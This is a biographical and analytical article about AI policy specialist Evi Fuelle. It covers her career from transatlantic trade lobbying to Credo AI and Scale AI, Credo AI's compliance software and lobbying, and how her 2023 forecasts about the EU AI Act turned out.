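# Evi Fuelle: career and work in AI policy

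## Education and posts, from transatlantic trade to Scale AI

Evi Fuelle is an American-educated specialist in technology policy. She is global AI policy lead at Scale AI, a US company that prepares data for developers to train AI models on and builds AI applications for businesses and governments. She is also a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs. Until some point in 2025 she was global policy director at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Several websites still introduce her by that title, but the Atlantic Council's *Evi Fuelle* page lists it among her previous jobs, and by July 2026 Akanksha Ray was Credo AI's director of global policy, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Akanksha Ray*.

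### AI governance and its two main texts

AI governance is the set of rules, records, tests and responsibilities by which an organisation controls how it builds, buys and uses AI. If a bank buys software that ranks job applicants, for example, someone there has to know that the software is in use, find out what data the vendor trained it on, check whether it marks down women or older applicants, and have the authority to switch it off. Much of this is ordinary management. Two official texts, the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, have given it a common vocabulary, and Fuelle's recent career has centred on both. In 2024 she spoke about each of them at conferences of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, as IAPP's *Evi Fuelle* records.

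The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risk that their use creates. It bans some practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified ill-treatment. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products like medical devices. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation and complete a formal assessment before sale. The deployer, who uses the system in their work, must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. In the example above, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

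Makers of chatbots and tools that generate realistic fake images mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Makers of spam filters, video games and most other software have almost no new duties. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate rules because they can serve many tasks and so cannot be classified by a single intended use.

The NIST framework is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its main difference from the EU AI Act is that it is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. NIST was collecting views on the plan in September 2021, when ITI (2021), a technology lobby group where Fuelle had once worked, submitted comments. NIST published the final text in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the bank, governing would mean deciding who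 is responsible for the hiring software. Mapping would mean writing down the software's purpose and whom it affects, and measuring would mean testing, for instance, whether it selects men and women at different rates. Managing would mean acting on the results by fixing the software, limiting its use or dropping it.

### Degrees and first jobs

Nearly all the information about Fuelle's education and posts comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations for which she has worked or spoken. The subjects of such biographies usually supply them. South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, states on its *Evi Fuelle* page that participants generate the descriptions. The biography there matches the openings of those at Credo AI's *Evi Fuelle*, the IAPP and the OECD's *Evi Fuelle* almost word for word, so the four count as one source (the OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly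 rich countries). That source is decent evidence for employers and job titles, since colleagues would soon notice a false one, but weaker evidence for achievements, because perhaps only the subject has judged who "led" or "launched" something.

Fuelle has a BA in international affairs, with a minor in political science, and a master's degree in EU policy, both from James Madison University, a public university in Virginia. The university taught the master's in partnership with the European University Institute, a postgraduate institution that European governments set up in Fiesole, outside Florence. The OECD and Credo AI biographies describe it as an MA in European Union Policy Studies with a concentration on economic and social policy, while the Atlantic Council biography lists an MA in political science with a concentration in EU policy studies. These are very probably the same degree,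 since both descriptions include the same two universities. No biography gives a graduation year. Fuelle came to AI from the study of EU policymaking rather than from law or computing.

Her earliest listed job was at the Trans-Atlantic Business Council, an association of American and European companies that lobbies governments on both sides for easier trade. She worked there on strengthening transatlantic relations and advancing trade agreements. The large agreement of those years was the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, which the United States and the European Union began negotiating in 2013 and never concluded, but it isn't named in any biography of her.

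She then moved to the Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee at the US Department of Commerce, which brings together the federal agencies that help American firms export, so that their programmes do not duplicate one another. The Atlantic Council's wording links the trade agreements to both this job and the Business Council, while older biographies link them only to the Business Council. The older version fits the committee's remit better, because the committee promotes exports and the Office of the US Trade Representative negotiates agreements. Both jobs came before 2015, and neither has a more exact date.

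### ITI and its first AI working group

Fuelle first worked on AI at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), where she worked from 2015 to 2019. ITI lobbies for the technology industry in Washington and abroad. *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly*, a 2017 Axios article, lists IBM, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple as members. Fuelle dealt with the members' senior government affairs staff. She covered cybersecurity and privacy, and also launched ITI's first AI working group, according to the Atlantic Council.

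That claim is plausible but hard to check. Only the Atlantic Council's biography includes it; the Credo AI, OECD and IAPP versions cover the same four years without it. Two submissions on AI that ITI made to the US government, in October 2018 and June 2019, mention neither Fuelle nor an ITI working group on AI. This is weak evidence against the claim, because lobby groups seldom name the staff behind such letters. John Miller, then vice president for policy, signed the 2018 submission.

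On 24 October 2017, ITI released a set of AI Policy Principles with separate recommendations for industry, for government and for partnerships between them, according to Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles Calling for Industry Responsibility*. ITI's president, Dean Garfield, described the principles as the product of a yearlong collaboration among member companies, according to Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles* (2017). An AI working group would be the natural place for that collaboration, but it is only a guess that this was Fuelle's group or that she helped draft the principles.

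In the principles, the companies promised to design AI with foreseeable misuse in mind, test for harmful bias and look for a "reasonable accountability framework" for decisions that machines make in place of people. In return, they asked governments to examine existing policy tools first and to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might hold the technology back. Explaining the motive to Axios, Garfield said the industry had stayed quiet in earlier debates about technology and society, and had come to see that public opinion would affect its freedom to innovate. Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, told Gizmodo that self-regulation was "letting the fox guard the henhouse", since nobody could punish a company that didn't follow the principles.

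In a submission on federal research strategy, the lobby group ITI (2018) repeated the warning about new laws, though it did ask for a national privacy law, chiefly to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. It also wanted more public research money and wider access to government data. The following June, in comments to NIST on technical standards, ITI (2019) argued that industry should lead the writing of standards and that companies should adopt them voluntarily. It wanted mandatory requirements only for matters like public safety, and elsewhere preferred "self-attestation", in which a company declares its own compliance.

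In its 2019 comments, ITI, by then representing more than 65 companies, asked the US government to define "safety-critical" and "non-safety-critical" AI so that officials would know where to apply more scrutiny. This crude sorting by risk resembled the EU's later approach and came almost two years before the European Commission proposed its own system. ITI attached no legal duties to its categories. Fuelle left ITI at some point in 2019, and none of this shows what she thought of the lobby's positions.

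### The EU Delegation

In 2019, Fuelle moved from companies that wanted few new rules to the Delegation of the European Union to the United States, in effect the EU's embassy in Washington. She was its advisor on digital economy policy until 2022, having joined when the EU was about to propose many new rules. Peter Fatelnig, a senior manager at the European Commission since 1998, was the minister-counsellor for the same subject in late 2020, according to the Institute for Education's *Artificial Intelligence in Human Context* (2020). Fuelle presumably worked for him, though no biography of her mentions a superior.

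According to the Atlantic Council, her task was to support the dossiers of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. Besides the AI Act, these included the Digital Services Act, on how online platforms handle illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act, on the conduct of the largest platforms. The Commission proposed both in December 2020, and the EU adopted them in 2022. The dossiers also included the EU–US Privacy Shield, which let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The EU's highest court struck it down in July 2020 because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection, and officials on both sides worked on a replacement for most of Fuelle's remaining time at the delegation.

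The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, about midway through her stay. Delegation staff explain such proposals to American officials and companies and report their reactions to Brussels, but they don't draft EU laws or vote on them. "Support" therefore most likely means this kind of explaining and reporting. She had just spent four years with the government affairs staff of American technology firms, which would have prepared her well for it.

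These dates place Fuelle at the delegation for the AI Act's proposal and the first round of debate, but not for the final negotiations. EU governments agreed their common position only in December 2022, the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal that December. The separate rules on general-purpose AI, which were not in the Commission's proposal, took their final shape after she left.

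### Credo AI and the move to Scale AI

In 2022 Fuelle joined Credo AI, where she led the policy team and helped product and research staff put AI policies into practice, as she told an interviewer in the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024). In March 2024 she appeared at a South by Southwest session that the European Union presented.

Fuelle moved to Scale AI between January and August 2025, but no announcement gives the exact date. She signed an article for Credo AI on 16 January, and by 15 August the Atlantic Council was describing her as global AI policy lead at Scale AI. The IAPP lists a talk by her, on benchmarking a company's AI governance programme, at its Global Privacy Summit in April 2025, and gives her employer as Credo AI. If she spoke in that role, she moved between late April and mid-August. However, the IAPP shows a single employer for all her contributions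 and still showed Credo AI in December 2025, months after she had left, so the listing is weak evidence of where she worked in April.

The other clue is a February 2025 advertisement for an AI Policy Lead at Scale AI in Washington. The person hired would lead the company's dealings on AI policy with Congress and the administration, and work with trade associations and standards bodies. These duties would suit a former ITI employee very well, but Fuelle's title includes the word "global", and nothing connects her with this vacancy.

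Fuelle may have joined Scale AI either before or after June 2025, when the social media company Meta took a 49% stake in it in a $14 billion deal. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) recounts that Meta also hired away Scale AI's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale AI had made its name in data labelling, in which people annotate text, images and other material so that models can learn from it. That September, its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told Axios that the company was expanding into AI applications and services, with a focus on government. Fuelle had therefore moved from a company that sells tools for controlling AI to one that supplies and builds it. In a July 2026 announcement, Scale AI (2026) named BP and the Mayo Clinic as new customers and appointed Francis deSouza as chief executive from 10 August.

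The public record of her work there is thin. The one clear entry is an event on 9 June 2026 in McLean, Virginia, about data governance for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The host, a US non-profit called BBB National Programs that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, billed Fuelle in advance as one of two moderators of breakout groups. In these groups, companies would work through hypothetical cases and judge how much risk they would accept. A policy director from ITI, her former employer, was among the speakers. The organisers announced Chatham House rules, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the lack of quotations from the event is unsurprising.

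### Fellowship, OECD group and Café Transatlantique

Fuelle is a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center, which studies technology and geopolitics. Think tanks give this title to outside experts who keep their main job elsewhere. She works on global AI policy, particularly how risk management can help large companies adopt AI.

She also sits on the OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability. The OECD groups its experts by sector and lists Fuelle under business. In February 2026 her OECD entry still gave her former employer, Credo AI, but her membership seems to be current, since the Atlantic Council and BBB National Programs' *Evi Fuelle* both list it alongside her job at Scale AI.

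Only the 2026 BBB National Programs biography credits her with founding Café Transatlantique, a network of more than 100 women who work on technology policy between Europe and the United States. The biography does not include a founding date or describe what the members do together.

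## The work of Credo AI's policy director

Navrina Singh founded Credo AI in 2020 and is its chief executive. The company sells software in which a business lists its AI systems, notes the risks of each one, stores test results and works through the rules that apply. A bank that buys hiring software could record it there, along with the name of the person responsible for it. Singh (2023) told US senators, in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, that customers ranged from some of the world's 2,000 largest companies to small firms. Fuelle mentioned financial services, insurance and healthcare among their industries. In all three, an automated decision can seriously harm someone, and regulators watched companies closely long before AI.

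### The job as Fuelle described it

The fullest account of the job is Fuelle's July 2024 interview with the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that assesses and certifies companies' AI. The institute interviewed her for a series profiling its members, which included Credo AI, and asked four friendly questions. The interview is a good source on how Fuelle saw the job, but not on how well she did it.

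Fuelle brought policymakers findings from AI researchers and Credo AI's customers, to show them "what works and what doesn't" when a company tries to build or use AI responsibly. Her policy team also explained to customers which risks policymakers worried about and how to find and reduce them. According to her OECD biography, Fuelle was also in charge of developing Credo AI's "policy philosophy" (presumably its general position on how governments should regulate AI) and managed relations with outside policy organisations.

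She gave no example of an official who changed a rule after hearing from her, and there is rarely a public record of such conversations. The work for customers is easier to trace because part of it went into a product.

### From a law to a task in the software

Credo AI coined the term "Policy Pack" for a module of its software that sets out what a law, a standard or a company's own policy requires of an AI system. Each pack contains controls, which are individual measures such as "test the system for bias". Each control contains requirements that specify the evidence someone has to supply.

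New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless someone has audited the tool for bias and the employer has given the required notices. The city's enforcement agency, DCWP, explains this rule in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

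The audit rests on a simple calculation, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool puts forward 80 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

To make a Policy Pack, Credo AI's policy team first reads the law, following new rules from first draft to enactment. Policy, legal and technical staff then turn the rules into a checklist. Credo AI's *Policy Pack Builder Tutorial* explains the remaining steps for customers who want to write their own packs, and the company's ready-made New York pack presumably has the same parts as those packs.

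For the bias audit, the writer would create a control and choose whether it applies to the whole use case or to each model. If the hiring tool contains two models, one that reads CVs and one that scores video interviews, the employer must supply evidence for both under a model-level control. The writer would then add the requirements. The software accepts several kinds of evidence, including text, uploaded files, data tables, yes/no answers and metrics. The impact ratio would be a metric, the auditor's report a file, and whether the employer has published the summary a yes/no answer. Once the writer publishes the pack, a manager can apply it to the hiring tool. The legal duty to audit for bias then becomes a task for someone on the data team, who has to calculate the impact ratio and enter it.

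A metric can also have an upper and a lower threshold. New York requires employers to publish the impact ratio but sets no pass mark, so whoever writes a threshold into the pack goes beyond the law and makes a small policy decision. Many companies use 0.8, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978. With that threshold, the tool in the example would fail at 0.75, although the employer could lawfully keep using it under Local Law 144.

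An unnamed start-up that matches people to jobs used the New York pack and reached full compliance within two months, according to the OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024). The start-up was probably AdeptID, a customer that ran a bias assessment on Credo AI's platform and then had Credo AI review the report. The OECD entry reads as if Credo AI supplied it, and it doesn't mention a regulator confirming the result. Credo AI called its review "third-party" and hadn't built the hiring tool, but it had sold AdeptID the software that produced the report.

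The same entry acknowledges that many organisations don't know each applicant's sex and race, which they need to calculate an impact ratio. The start-up had asked people to report this information themselves. Some people refuse because they are concerned about privacy or fear discrimination, so the data can be incomplete or unrepresentative. A person or software could guess instead, but either method can introduce its own biases.

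### Defining good practice

Asked about the biggest challenges in the work, Fuelle named the problem of defining "what good looks like" when a company designs or uses AI, which Credo AI had been working on since its founding. The missing pass mark in New York is an example of this problem. Singh had used the same phrase with the senators. She argued that there was no single definition of a fair algorithm, because fairness depends so much on context, and that assessors should be able to choose among many metrics. She added that the organisation building a system should have a say in what counts as acceptable performance. That is sensible in so far as the builders know the system best, but it also lets them help set the standard by which they are judged.

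Fuelle's answer to the problem was a library of risk scenarios and controls inside the software. A risk scenario describes a way an AI system could go wrong, and the controls are measures against it. The staff drew on academic research, their own experience and the work of NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Fuelle called the library the most extensive on the market but gave no count or comparison. Such a library should help a company notice a risk it would otherwise have missed, but it can't determine how much of that risk is acceptable, which seems to be the harder part.

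She gave two kinds of reason for caring about this. The commercial one was that companies that govern their AI well will earn more trust, which will set their brands apart from competitors. She offered no evidence for this in the interview. Singh and Ray (2025), in *America's AI Action Plan*, later made a similar argument and cited a survey in which only 32% of American adults said they trusted AI. The figure shows that people distrust AI, but not that they would trust a company more for keeping good records about it.

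The other reason was social. Fuelle said the work was important to her "because it will determine the type of society in which our future generations live". She wanted those generations to have access to AI and wanted AI to serve humanity. The lesson she had drawn from the job was to keep learning about what the models can do and how quickly institutions can adapt to them. She also warned against judging AI's effect on society from personal experience alone.

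### Panels, a summit and press quotations

In April 2024 Fuelle spoke at the IAPP's Global Privacy Summit in Washington, on a panel about putting the NIST framework and similar guidance into practice. Credo AI lists the other speakers as Reva Schwartz of NIST, Ashley Casovan of the IAPP and Chloe Autio, an independent consultant. Credo AI was also a "foundational supporter" of the IAPP's work on AI governance, so Fuelle wasn't invited for her expertise alone.

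She also spoke at Credo AI's own summit that year, according to the company's speaker page. Credo AI said afterwards that the policy panels covered many texts, including the EU AI Act, Colorado's AI law, Singapore's testing framework and voluntary codes of conduct, to help companies navigate them. Fuelle later drew seven principles for companies from the event.

Singh made Credo AI's other appearances. She testified to a House subcommittee in September 2022, took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum in November 2023, and discussed AI rules on CNBC and Bloomberg in March 2024. She also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, and on the same OECD expert group as Fuelle. Fuelle may well have helped Singh prepare for the Senate forum, as a policy director normally would for a chief executive, but that is a guess.

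The Atlantic Council also says that Bloomberg Law, Fast Company, Built In, TechTarget and Semafor have quoted Fuelle. It gives no headlines or dates, and brief searches of the five outlets found none of the quotations, which may be behind paywalls or deep in longer articles. For now, her own articles are a much better guide to her views.

### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

One of those articles, *Credo AI Joins New NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium Dedicated to Trustworthy AI* (Fuelle, Eisenberg and Gamboa, 2024), announced that Credo AI was a full member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. It appeared on 8 February 2024, the day NIST launched the consortium, a group of outside organisations that would help the agency develop ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy.

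They argued that companies of all sizes struggled to identify AI risks and lacked technical expertise, particularly with generative AI. Most were building on other people's models, so buyers and developers had to evaluate systems they couldn't inspect. Standard methods of testing and disclosure would help both. This case for the consortium is reasonable, but halfway through, the article turns into an advertisement for Credo AI's NIST Policy Pack, with an invitation to talk to the company's staff.

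More than 280 organisations were members, according to NIST, so membership was less of a distinction than the tone suggests. Fuelle's own part in the work is unknown because she and her co-authors didn't say who would represent the company.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. On 29 May 2026 the consortium became the NIST AI Consortium, which FedScoop described as part of a wider shift in approach under President Trump. Neither name now includes the word "safety". The consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promotes American AI technology. Some earlier work continues, and NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security. Existing members could stay if they signed an amended agreement, but it is unclear whether Credo AI did.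 In July NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that not much had been happening.

Members may now publish only a short set statement about their role without clearing it with NIST first, according to the agency's *AI Consortium FAQs*. The statement includes a line saying that NIST "does not endorse any product or service used". Under the amended agreement, a longer piece such as the 2024 article would need the agency's approval.

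### Advising governments while selling compliance

Fuelle's job had an inherent conflict of interest because she told governments what good AI rules would look like, while her employer earned money by helping companies comply with AI rules.

Credo AI advertised the connection. It called itself a "trusted partner" of policymakers and regulators, and pointed out that its staff had worked at the European Commission, technology trade associations and the US Department of Commerce. Fuelle's earlier career covers the last two and comes close to the first. The company also told customers that its discussions with policymakers informed its Policy Packs. Her access to officials was therefore useful to Credo AI both as a way of influencing rules and as a feature of the product.

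In June 2022, the year Fuelle joined, Credo AI sent New York City comments on Local Law 144, praising the city for regulating hiring tools before any other jurisdiction in the United States or Europe and setting a precedent others could follow. Every city that followed would have been a market for another Policy Pack. Credo AI also launched a "readiness pack" for the EU AI Act while negotiators were still debating the text, and warned in its announcement of fines of up to 7% of global revenue.

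Singh's Senate statement is more troubling. She urged Congress to consider requiring companies to publish impact assessments and report what share of their investment went to AI safety and governance. She then offered Credo AI's own "AI Trust Reports" as one way to provide this transparency. The statement is Singh's, but Fuelle led the team that developed the company's policy positions.

There is also a good case for Credo AI's lobbying. Officials who write AI rules seldom see companies try to follow them. Credo AI's staff see this at many companies, and they have to turn every vague phrase into something a person can do. The problem with applicants' data in New York is an example of what they can learn this way, and anyone drafting a bias law ought to hear about it. Governments also hear a lot from technology companies that would prefer fewer rules, as ITI's submissions show, so a lobbyist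 with the opposite incentive may do some good. Singh (2022) told the House subcommittee that companies wanted guidance on responsible AI, and rejected the idea that regulation would drive them abroad.

Singh's testimony also shows the limits of the firm's view. Companies that pay for governance software are more likely than most to welcome governance, so they don't represent the rest. A firm like Credo AI gains most from duties that a customer can meet with documents, tests and records, and less from an outright ban or from courts that make companies pay for harm after the event. Officials would do well to trust such a firm on whether a rule is workable, but to seek advice elsewhere on whether they need the rule at all.

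At a Connecticut meeting about regulating AI, Erick Aldana of Credo AI said that laws on bias in lending would not account for techniques like reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Susan Frederick, who headed a task force on AI for state legislatures, had different advice: "Don't reinvent the wheel." News 12 Connecticut reported both remarks. Aldana may be right about the law, but officials who hear him should know what his company sells.

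Akanksha Ray, a later director of global policy, came to Credo AI from the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Ray and Singh welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which favours lighter regulation, and were pleased that it reflected several of the company's recommendations. They then listed six things that Credo AI's software and staff could do for government agencies and businesses. The company still mixed policy with salesmanship, as it had in Fuelle's time, but its pitch had changed. In 2023 Singh had asked for mandatory disclosure and a federal body with the power to regulate AI. Now she and Ray stressed trust as a way to speed up adoption, and offered the software as protection against "an uncertain and fragmented regulatory landscape".

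## Articles on the EU AI Act, and how their forecasts turned out

In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Fuelle wrote two articles about it for Credo AI's website. The first predicted what the law would require of general-purpose AI, and when. The second described a trial of the draft law and argued for changes to the draft.

### Three approaches to general-purpose AI

Fuelle's *How Businesses can Prepare for the EU AI Act* appeared on 14 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft law classified AI systems by their use, which didn't suit large language models. Credo AI's staff had just spent a few days in Brussels discussing this problem, and the article compared the approaches of the three EU lawmaking institutions. The Commission proposes a law, the Council (the member states' governments) and the elected Parliament each settle on their own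 version, and the three then negotiate a common text.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal largely left general-purpose AI unregulated unless someone adapted it for a high-risk use. Fuelle attributed this to an "exemption clause" in Article 28, which is a loose description. The proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose AI, and Article 28 covered companies that take over a provider's duties by modifying a high-risk system. Still, the practical result was much as she described. If a bank had turned a language model into a hiring tool, the duties would have fallen on the bank rather than the model's maker.

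In December 2022 the Council agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should also apply to general-purpose AI, but only through an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission issues later under an existing law. The Commission would first have to consult and study the likely effects. Further acts could set out how a model's maker must cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems on it.

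The Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so here Fuelle had to forecast. She expected four duties:

1. Developers of general-purpose AI would test it for reasonably foreseeable risks and expected outcomes.
2. They would also test it against specific standards of safety, performance and quality.
3. "Downstream providers" would write extensive documentation, similar to a model card (a short public description of a model's performance, risks and safeguards).
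4. These duties would last for the model's whole life, so that companies would have to report significant updates.

The list is confusing about who has to do what because it swaps two terms used at the top of the article. There, "providers" are companies like OpenAI and Google that make the models, and "developers" are companies like Jasper and Copy.ai that build applications on them. Someone at Jasper could easily have concluded from the list that the documentation was mainly Jasper's job, but the final Act gives most of it to the model's maker.

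Otherwise, the forecast of the Parliament's position was good. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that an adviser to a member of the Parliament later described the aims as early identification of risks, more testing of performance, safety and cybersecurity, and more documentation. Fuelle had just been talking to people in Brussels, so the forecast was probably closer to good reporting than to prediction.

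### The forecasts checked

The article also gave dates and figures. The dates need some care because an EU law is made in several stages. First, negotiators reach a political agreement on the contents. The Parliament and the Council then formally adopt the finished text. The law legally exists once it enters into force, but people have to obey each part only from its date of application, which can be years later.

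Negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed on 21 May, according to Gstrein and colleagues. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| Forecast of April 2023 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose AI | The Act has them, and they have applied since 2 August 2025 | Right |
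| Final text by December 2023 "at the latest" | Political agreement in December 2023, formal adoption in May 2024 | Right about the deal, wrong about the text |
| Enforceable as soon as 2025 | Bans applied from February 2025; the main high-risk duties apply from December 2027 | Right for a small part of the Act |
| Fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover | Up to €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Too low for the worst breaches, too high for the rest |
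| A companion AI Liability Directive | The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 | Wrong |

The first forecast was right in outline, but it was too broad on testing and omitted copyright. Under the final Act, makers of general-purpose models must generally document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them for dangers and reduce those dangers. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so the size of the training run can bring extra duties regardless of how the model is used. The EU kept judging the severity of risk by context for AI systems, as Fuelle had expected, but added the computing threshold for models.

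She expected the Parliament to hold its key vote on 26 April 2023 and the negotiations to take four or five months. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, and negotiators reached a deal almost six months later.

Fuelle's article correctly reported the highest fines in the Commission's proposal. The percentages apply to worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the ceiling is the percentage or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, 6% would have been €120 million. Under the final Act, the same company could be fined up to €140 million for a banned practice but only €60 million for breaking the high-risk duties. The article also warned that fines would be higher than under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose 4% ceiling would be €80 million for this company. That proved true only for banned practices. Eduverse's *Remedies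 and penalties* sets out both the ordinary fines and the separate regime for makers of general-purpose models, which has the same ceiling as the high-risk duties, 3% or €15 million.

Fuelle's clearest forecasting error concerned the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. A rejected job applicant, for example, would normally have to prove that a fault in how a company made or used the software caused the rejection, which is hard to do from outside. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would also have created a presumption of causality, so in some cases the company would have had to disprove the link between its fault and the harm. Fuelle pointed out that the directive shared the AI Act's definitions,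 so a company that broke the Act could also be in a weaker position in court. This was a fair reading of the proposal, but she wrote that the directive "will use" those definitions, as if its adoption were certain.

Lawmakers suspended work on the AI Liability Directive until they had finished the AI Act. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, set out a new timetable for adopting it in January 2025. The Commission announced that year that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so in October. A revised Product Liability Directive did become law. It lets courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules, so part of Fuelle's warning still holds under that law. However, it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the job applicant.

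### The 2026 delay

No one could reasonably have expected Fuelle to foresee the delay to the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for software for uses like hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The main reasons the amending law gives for the delay are that the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the duties were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on the standards being ready. The Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

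The Act also has a generous exception for older systems. A vendor that lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

General-purpose models got no such delay. Their makers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office, rather than a national authority, is therefore generally responsible for a chatbot sold by the company that made its model.

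The article's main advice was that companies should start preparing "today". This was sound for makers of general-purpose models, whose duties applied a little over two years later. But Fuelle extended it to companies "using AI in any form", most of which have few or no duties under the Act. A bank that began preparing its hiring software in April 2023 started more than four and a half years before the high-risk duties apply. Some of that work would have been useful anyway, such as listing the bank's AI systems and naming someone responsible for each. Detailed compliance work based on that spring's drafts would have needed redoing. The article, which ended with an invitation to book a demo of Credo AI's software, didn't distinguish between these two kinds of work.

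### Open Loop's trial of the draft

Fuelle's *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes* (5 September 2023) describes Credo AI's part in Open Loop, a Meta-supported programme that tests draft laws with companies. The idea comes from product design, where firms show users an early version before building the final product. According to Open Loop's *How we work*, the organisers first identify what lawmakers want to achieve and which requirements look unclear or expensive. They then recruit officials, academics, civil society groups and companies, and write a practical guide to complying with the draft. The companies try it on their own products and report on its clarity, cost and side effects.

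In the simpler first phase of the AI Act trial, 62 people from 53 companies read extracts from the Commission's 2021 draft on a closed online forum over three weeks in June and July 2022. They answered multiple-choice questions and discussed made-up cases (Andrade and Zarra, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Fuelle took part for Credo AI with two colleagues, Susannah Shattuck and Ehrik Aldana. She also spoke on a panel at the opening event, where the keynote speaker was Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act.

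Fuelle called the exercise "hands-on testing", but this phase was more of a well-organised consultation. On technical documentation, for example, the researchers asked companies how confident they were that they could describe their systems, but didn't have them write the documents and check the results. They also didn't check whether each company had correctly identified its own role under the draft.

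A consultation like this is a good way to find unworkable wording. The draft required training data to be "free of errors" and "complete", and the participants, who work with data every day, answered that no real dataset is either. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". But little of this change can be credited to the trial, because the Parliament was already considering similar wording and the organisers showed it to the participants.

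The method is less able to show whether a law would protect anyone. All the participants worked for companies, most of which the Act would regulate, and Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that this may have biased the answers. Forty-two of the 53 companies had fewer than 50 employees, so the results may not hold for large firms. Most of the companies had joined by personal invitation, and five, including Credo AI, sold AI governance products. Meta, which makes general-purpose models itself, helped design and run the trial and offered advertising credits to selected companies that joined the second phase. A complaint about cost should therefore count for less than a concrete example of a sentence that nobody could follow, though the answers may still be accurate.

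Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act* says the final law included many of its key recommendations, such as clearer definitions and more guidance. Many others wanted the same changes, so this is weak evidence of influence. Fuelle wrote that Credo AI had helped to "influence and shape the policy debate". This claim is modest and plausible, but she named no provision that changed as a result.

### When a company is both provider and user

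Fuelle's first argument was that the line between a provider and a user (called a "deployer" in the final Act) is often blurred. Her example was a company that develops its own model to predict credit risk or detect fraud.

A bank that developed its own credit model is one of the easier cases, because it is clear who is responsible. The draft's definition of a provider also covered a company that developed a system for its own use, so the bank would have been both provider and user. Meeting both sets of duties would have been a lot of work.

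In the trial, 45% of the 48 people who answered said the distinction between a user and a provider is not always clear. Many of their companies built products on other firms' models, or had customers who supplied the training data. In one exercise, a hospital used a model from another company. Most participants called the hospital the user, but several said this could change if the hospital fed in new data or built the model into its own software.

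In another exercise, an online retailer hired a consultancy to build a model for selecting job candidates. The consultancy used an open-source framework from a "social technology company" and training data from a marketing firm, and the model was biased against women. Participants most often held the retailer liable, followed by the consultancy. Some blamed the marketing firm, and few blamed the maker of the framework. Meta, a social technology company, originally developed PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework.

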